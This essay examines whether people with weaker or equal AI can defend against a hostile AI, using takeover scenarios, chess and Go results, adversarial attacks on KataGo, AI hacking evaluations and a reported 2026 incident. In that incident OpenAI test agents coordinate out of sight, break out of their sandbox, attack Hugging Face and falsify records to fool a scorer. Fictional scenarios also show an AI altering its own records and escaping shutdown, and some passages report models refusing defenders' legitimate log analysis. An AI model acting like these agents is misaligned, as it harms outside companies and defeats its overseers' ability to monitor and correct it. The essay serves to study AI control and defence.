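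Finnveden favoured offering such deals but did not expect them to prevent takeover reliably. He thought the AIs would find a way to communicate, and that sufficiently advanced AIs could make accusations too complicated for people to judge. He also expected them to try to ensure that each kept some power after the takeover, so that they would need fewer promises. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

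Whether a reward works depends largely on what the AI wants. In the numerical example from the discussion of Karnofsky's argument, a reward of 10 for reporting a plot was enough to stop an AI from joining a plot that would gain it 10. If the AI would gain 1,000, the same reward fails once it thinks the plot has more than a 2% chance of success. Davidson argued that a modest payment would satisfy an AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last, and that a few people could offer it without everyone's agreement. Finnveden agreed about such AIs, suggesting that a large bitcoin wallet might do, but he was concerned about AIs that want as much as possible. He added that giving an AI lasting legal rights or real bargaining power would probably need a government. Davidson accepted that AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals and that people might well not.

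### A story with closer rivals

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck when he had to say who builds the loyal analysts, because nobody would have the skill until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story with better-armed defenders, though it was not written as a reply to Buterin. In it, two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, Elaris Labs, delays using a faster but less readable way of reasoning until it can keep its AI honest, and as a result its system, Elara-3, is largely trustworthy. The story also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than *AI 2027* does.

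Agent-4 again has hostile goals. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with DeepCent's AI. When American officials have Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave the human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. It then puts itself on the internet for anyone to run, and over a dozen governments that fear American dominance adopt it. The loyal AI therefore doesn't stop the hostile one from escaping or spreading, and some of the people Agent-4 threatens choose to help it.

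The hostile AIs gain weapons but estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and that chance will fall as Elara-3 improves with America's greater computing power. They offer a deal, backed by the threat of war. Elara-3 and the White House accept, and the hostile AIs get three quarters of the universe beyond Earth. Their threat resembles those that Finnveden raised as an objection to the strategy-stealing assumption. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States makes a smaller concession, giving the weaker Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

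In comments published with the new story, Kokotajlo called its events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he took them seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. The story's main author admitted that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He thinks more developers near the front make both trustworthy and hostile AIs more likely, and he is unsure which would prevail. He writes that if the hostile AIs had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them, they would have won by using whichever kinds of attack were hardest to defend against.

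## Chess and Go players with weaker programs against stronger ones

Kokotajlo and Davidson could only guess how far a friendly AI can lag behind a hostile one and still protect people. Chess players can quantify a similar problem because programs have outplayed the best people for decades, slightly weaker programs are easy to get, and ratings measure the gap between any two players.

### What a weaker program is worth

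The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players by their results against one another. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player whose opponent has a higher rating can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. With no gap the expected score is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player collects ten points for every one that the weaker player gets.

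The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2,882, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, and the best programs are above 3,600. A person rated 2,800 who plays a 3,600 program alone can expect about 0.01 points a game. If the person lets a weaker program choose every move, the expected score depends on that program's rating.

| Who chooses the moves | Gap to the 3,600 program | Expected score |
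|---|---|---|
| Person rated 2,800 | 800 | 0.01 |
| Program rated 3,000 | 600 | 0.03 |
| Program rated 3,200 | 400 | 0.09 |
| Program rated 3,400 | 200 | 0.24 |
| Program rated 3,500 | 100 | 0.36 |

A program rated 3,000 is stronger than any person who has ever played, but it loses nearly every game against one rated 3,600. Most of the benefit of a helper comes from closing the last few hundred points of the rating gap, which fits Kokotajlo's worry that a helper can be superhuman and still be too far behind.

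An expected score of 0.24 can mean winning about a quarter of the games, or drawing nearly half of them and winning none. The difference matters outside chess because a society under attack may only need to avoid losing. The 800-point gap is less certain than the 200-point one because the best programs now play mostly against each other and rarely against people.

### Two matches in 2014

Two chess enthusiasts in California, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, tested whether a grandmaster with an old program could hold off a new one. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes the first match, which he played in July 2014. He used the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3,050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3,290. He lost three games and drew one.

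Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-best player, played Stockfish in the second match on 23 August. Klein's *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, published the next day, reported that Stockfish had won 3–1. In the first two games, Nakamura had help from Rybka running on a 2008 laptop. In the last two he played without help, but he had the white pieces and Stockfish started a pawn short. Stockfish ran on a new eight-core desktop computer, without its opening library or tables of solved endgames. Stockfish won each half of the match 1½–½.

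Nitro's *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23*, the organisers' announcement, gives Nakamura's rating as 2,787. Klein puts Stockfish above 3,200 and Rybka about 200 points below it. By the Elo formula, the expected score from two ordinary games against Stockfish is less than 0.2 points for Nakamura alone and about 0.5 for Rybka alone. Nakamura scored 0.5 in his two games with Rybka's help and 0.5 in the two with an extra pawn. The pawn and the white pieces therefore seem to have helped him about as much as the program did, though two games of each kind are far too few to be sure.

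Across the two matches, grandmasters using Rybka scored one point in six games. The ratings predict about 1.3 points for Rybka alone, so there is no sign that the grandmasters helped. They may have helped a little, because Rybka's slower computer probably made the real gap in strength wider than the ratings suggest.

Naroditsky's account shows that his own judgment sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In the first game he followed Rybka's top suggestion without thinking and lost a pawn for nothing. Rybka also missed an attack on his king that he had seen coming. In the second he held a blocked position for more than 50 moves, then grew tired and quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly ranked best. In the third he rejected the right move, which Rybka had recommended. He drew the fourth after choosing his opening against Rybka's recommendation. The pawns locked together so that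 neither side could make progress, and Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth until the rules ended the game.

His most useful decision was to choose a type of position where Stockfish's extra calculation mattered little. Defenders outside chess could do something similar, for example by keeping critical systems simple and slow to change. Stockfish still broke through the blocked position in the second game, so this approach doesn't remove the stronger side's advantage.

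### Teams against programs alone

The idea of people and chess programs playing as partners dates back at least to the 1970s. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, made it a form of competition. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each consulting a program and a database, and tied 3–3. Both players had the same tools, so the match did not test whether a player with a weaker program could beat a stronger program.

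Online "freestyle" tournaments later allowed any mixture of people and programs. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two American amateurs skilled at using chess software, won the first big one, in 2005, ahead of grandmasters. For some years, people who knew when to distrust a program could do better than the program alone. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that this advantage would last. In a 2017 tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human team came third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with the right operator could beat the top programs. Programs have improved since, which presumably leaves people with fewer mistakes to correct.

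Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though they usually did better than people alone (Design Meets AI, *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*). According to MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI to begin with and where the task was to create something, but often fell short when the task was to make a decision.

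These results partly support the aided baseline, since people usually did better with AI help than without it. They also suggest that defenders whose AI is better than they are may lose by overruling it, as Naroditsky did in his third game. But deferring to the AI is safe only if it is trusted. Wei Dai makes the same point with a chess example in the dispute over strategy-stealing. The experiments used systems from before mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, so human involvement probably lowers performance in more cases now.

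### A weaker program that beat a stronger one

Elo ratings assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, but this assumption failed badly in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a new program on games against a frozen copy of it. The new program could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not the network's internal workings.

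Wang and colleagues' first attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker the win. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from doing this and trained a second attacker. This one used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, and found a deeper flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

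This attacker won 97% of games against a KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to be much stronger than any person. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. No single scale can describe these results, because by the Elo formula a 97% win rate would place the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it would have to be higher still.

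Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to exploit the flaw by studying the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help during play. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He also won six of nine against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, according to *Human games*, a page the researchers published.

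Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo is the best evidence from games that people with weaker AI can beat a stronger one. The defenders' AI can be much weaker than the attacker's if it can find a blind spot. But the attack required a fixed copy of KataGo to train against. A developer has such a copy of its own AI and could search it for weaknesses before any takeover attempt. A government facing another country's AI might not have one, and an AI that keeps changing would be a harder target.

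A hostile AI could also use the same method. If people rely on monitors or assistants that anyone can download, as Buterin's plan for local defences would encourage, an attacker can practise against private copies until it finds a flaw. It may not need a copy of the exact system, since the program trained against KataGo also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero without further training.

### The attempts to repair KataGo

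KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions, which had trained against the flaw for much longer. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, adds a result for the December 2023 version. The table combines these findings, but the attackers differ from row to row, and some rates come from only 40 or 50 games.

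| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The repairs made attacks harder but did not stop them. Another attacker found a different flaw in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which makes the program give away two stones for no reason. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo examined more positions.

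Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move. A new attacker, which had never seen the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. In the other repair, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind today's language models. A ring attack beat that program in 78% of games.

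Such a flaw should have been easy to fix in Go, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program is far better than any person, and a person can explain the defence to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage over defenders. But they also found that defending against an attack that doesn't change takes little computing power. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Defenders can therefore do well if they see each attack and survive it, but they would not get that chance against a takeover that succeeds the first time. KataGo added a new, very strong network to its training site in April 2026, and the win rates above may not apply to it.

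### What carries over to conflict between societies

In chess, help from a program weaker than the opponent can be worth far more than human skill alone. Go players who are stronger on average can still be vulnerable to a particular attack. Both lessons plausibly apply to conflicts between societies, but the numbers don't, because games leave out much of what makes real conflicts hard to predict.

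Chess and Go have fixed rules, so Stockfish cannot move twice, hack Nakamura's laptop or bribe the organisers, whereas a hostile AI can look for whichever kind of attack people have prepared for least. Outside these games, people can also change the rules, for example by cutting the power to a data centre or banning a dangerous product. Players take turns, so consulting a program puts them at little disadvantage, as in Grace's calculator example and when making a single large decision, but people defending a computer network under attack get no such pause.

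The two sides start equal in chess, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with almost all the world's money, factories and soldiers. Chess players know that extra material can make up for less skill. Before Elo ratings, they ranked one another by the head start each needed against the strongest players, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*, which reports on a 2015 contest in which a top program gave grandmasters extra pawns. In Go, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone head start, apparently without using the program's known flaws.

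Suppose, as an invented rule, that each doubling of resources is worth 50 rating points. A side with 99% of resources is about 6.6 doublings ahead of a side with 1%, or about 330 points. Against the 3,600 program, this would raise the expected score of the 2,800 person from 0.01 to 0.06, and of the 3,400 helper from 0.24 to 0.68. On these figures, the resource advantage makes people the favorites only if they also have good AI. If each doubling were worth 150 points, the person could win without any helper, so the answer depends on how much resources are worth relative to skill, which nobody knows for real conflicts.

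Both players in chess or Go also see the whole board. When Naroditsky lost, he knew who his opponent was and that they were playing. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI gathers money and accomplices while people think it is harmless. A weaker AI might then be most useful for noticing that something is wrong, an ability that chess ratings don't measure. Secrecy could also help the defenders, since an attacker can't plan around precautions it doesn't know about.

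Finally, Rybka had no reason to help Stockfish win. If a 3,400-rated helper secretly threw the game with probability q, the expected score would fall from 0.24 to 0.24 × (1 − q). A person who would score 0.01 alone would still do better with the helper unless q were above about 96%. The threshold is that high only because a disloyal chess program can do no worse than lose a game that the person would have lost anyway. An AI helper with access to a country's weapons or power stations could do serious damage in a conflict that people might otherwise have avoided.

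## Cyberattack and defence in 2026

Computer security resembles a conflict with a hostile AI more closely than chess does, because intruders choose their own methods and hide while using them. In 2026, AI attackers faced defenders who used AI, both in simulations and in a real break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Attacking a network that nobody guards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI systems since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a system must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and later built simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

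In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on public sale. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer Mythos also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

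In these tests, AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was guarding the network, it lacked the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the figures are not the odds that an AI could take over a company's network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and it repeated this caveat in May. The opponent in these tests is weaker than the baseline of unaided humanity, since even a company with no AI usually has somebody who reads security alerts.

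A rough calculation suggests how much a guard might matter. Suppose defenders have the same chance d of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. The April model's success rate would then be

0.3 × (1 − d)³²

and the May model's would start from 0.6 instead. The values of d in the table are invented.

| Chance of stopping the attacker at each step | Mythos in April | Mythos in May |
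|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

Even a poor guard would help a lot, because a long attack gives the defenders many chances to notice it. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't learn to hide better and that defenders who notice the attack stop it. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second failed at OpenAI in June and July.

Tests that include defenders are rarer. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest to a direct test of the aided baseline. Its AI attacker plays a patient, well-resourced intruder on simulated networks of increasing realism, while AI defenders harden the network, watch for intrusions and respond as they happen. With defenders present, the attacker succeeded in 0 to 55% of attempts, depending on the scenario, and it never succeeded on several set-ups. In several scenarios, a smaller specialised model running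 on the defenders' own computers defended as well as the frontier model.

That last result is good news for defenders whose AI is weaker than the attacker's, and it fits the idea that a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the intruder. Some of the benefit may come from hardening the network, which is ordinary maintenance and doesn't require outwitting the attacker. Still, a defence that fails 55% of the time would not reassure a power company, and the smaller model matched the larger one only in some scenarios.

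The consulting firm Booz Allen also tested AI models against a defended network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software so that it could measure what they could do alone, and the test may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. It scored the models using network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors. Such sensors protect a real company only if somebody acts on what they record. AISI is building its own tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

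### Arming defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. OpenAI has a programme for defenders called Daybreak. Drexler and Carlsmith both hope that people can use a period of advantage to make the world harder to attack, and these programmes try to do this.

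*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that in about a month the partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank used the newer model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

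Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

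The share of flaws repaired has not improved since. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Its dashboard had shown 421 patches in late August. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers were fixing about three flaws a day, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take four years.

Outsiders doubt some of these numbers. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic has since corrected some of its totals, and says in *About this dashboard*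 (2026) that three of them fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details, and he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

If many of the unpatched flaws are trivial, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks. But if Schneier is right that other models are just as good, attackers could already have found the same flaws with models on public sale, and Glasswing gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic intended.

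A shortage of capable AI does not seem to be holding defenders back. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that Anthropic considers weaker at security work than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. The flaws were in their own code, so they did not have to persuade a volunteer to look at them. AISI spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own research platform with several frontier models, and found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A weaker model can apparently do more good than a stronger one if its user has the authority to change the code and the stronger model's user can only report flaws to a stranger. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them.

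How long the head start lasts depends on how soon attackers get similar models. In July AISI estimated that two leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held, which it may not, a model as capable as Mythos Preview on those tasks would have become available for anyone to download between early August and early November. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched one in eight of the reported open-source flaws, though Anthropic had reported many of the others only recently. Patches also protect only those who install them, and many businesses are slow to do so.

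On 6 October Anthropic widened access for security professionals, announcing three levels that let them use its strongest models with fewer automatic refusals. Hugging Face had needed similar access in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700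 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

The dates in the table come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual network activity | Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI shuts the service down, makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July |
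| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | OpenAI does not intervene |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates and stops the test |
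| 20 July | The two companies find that they are tracing the same stolen credentials | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and OpenAI needed 23 days from its first alert to make the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

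The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

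AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and then analyse it. The company's monitoring system uses language models to sort security signals from the daily noise, and it discovered the intrusion by combining those signals. Staff then wanted AI to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. Leading commercial models, which they tried first, refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The company advises others to choose such a model and have it ready before an attack.

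The refusals illustrate the handicap that Barten and Martin expected law-abiding defenders to have. The attacking agents ran without the usual safeguards, while the defenders' first choice of AI was restricted by rules written to stop attackers.

GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the main attacker, an unreleased model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. So a weaker AI helped the defenders, but mostly after the damage was done. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

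The attack also faded partly for reasons unrelated to defence. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not discover why. An attacker that kept its agents running might have stayed active for longer.

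### An equal AI that nobody had switched on

OpenAI was in a much better position than Hugging Face because it owned the computers the agents were using and had AI as capable as theirs. Its commercial products include an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI made these measurements itself after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check its report.

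If the measurements are right, the capability gap was zero and a working defence existed, but OpenAI had left it out of the tests to measure the models' full ability. Yudkowsky's complaint that people fail to build defences in advance applies here in a milder form, since OpenAI had built this one but not used it where it was needed. Human judgement also failed when the monitoring tool gave a warning on 27 June and the staff on duty advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

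Better monitors would also have had to cope with agents tampering with the evidence. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work, and they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified passages, all of them small. There were over a thousand records, each extremely long, so the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

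The agents cooperated readily, and some gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs from rival developers cooperating just as readily.

### From a break-in to a takeover

Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. On either account, they wanted a good score and were not trying to gain power over anyone. Their behaviour is still worrying, because they broke into a company for a trivial reward and some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task.

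Security specialists disagree about how much the incident changes. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and expects criminals to copy the approach. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends treating such claims as marketing until somebody independent confirms them. It describes the techniques as ordinary and only the autonomy as new, and notes that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks on hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face's records and the METR investigation have since confirmed the main facts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it is a major warning shot and might be the last.

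The agents also repeated finished work, issued incoherent commands and often failed to hide, according to an analysis that Mexico Business News cites. But they were not easy to catch. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts concealed the few that worked. An AI in Bostrom's covert preparation phase would want to be far less conspicuous, and nobody has yet tested whether a weaker AI would notice such an AI.

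Perfect hacking would not guarantee a takeover. Suppose it guaranteed the first three steps of the hypothetical five-step plan, and the attacker had a 0.5 chance at each of the last two, gaining control of weapons or infrastructure and defeating the response. The attacker would then succeed with probability 0.5², or 0.25, instead of 0.03. This eightfold increase means computer security matters a great deal, but most such attempts would still fail unless hacking also helped with the last two steps, as it might if the attacker could hack weapons or factories.

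OpenAI ended its incident by deleting the accounts the agents had created, shutting down their workloads and locking away the models. It could do this because the agents depended on its computers. Nobody would have that option against an AI that had copied itself to machines around the world. In 2025, RAND researchers published a paper on ways to counter such a rogue AI, including the use of specialised AI.

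Such a hunter would be a weaker or equal AI working for people. Judging by the events of July, it would have to recognise the rogue AI among a great deal of harmless activity, which Hugging Face's system managed within days, and act faster than OpenAI's staff did. It would also need permission to act on other people's computers, in countries that might not agree. Governments would probably have to settle those permissions before an emergency, because Hugging Face's engineers found that leading commercial models refused to read the log of an attack for them.
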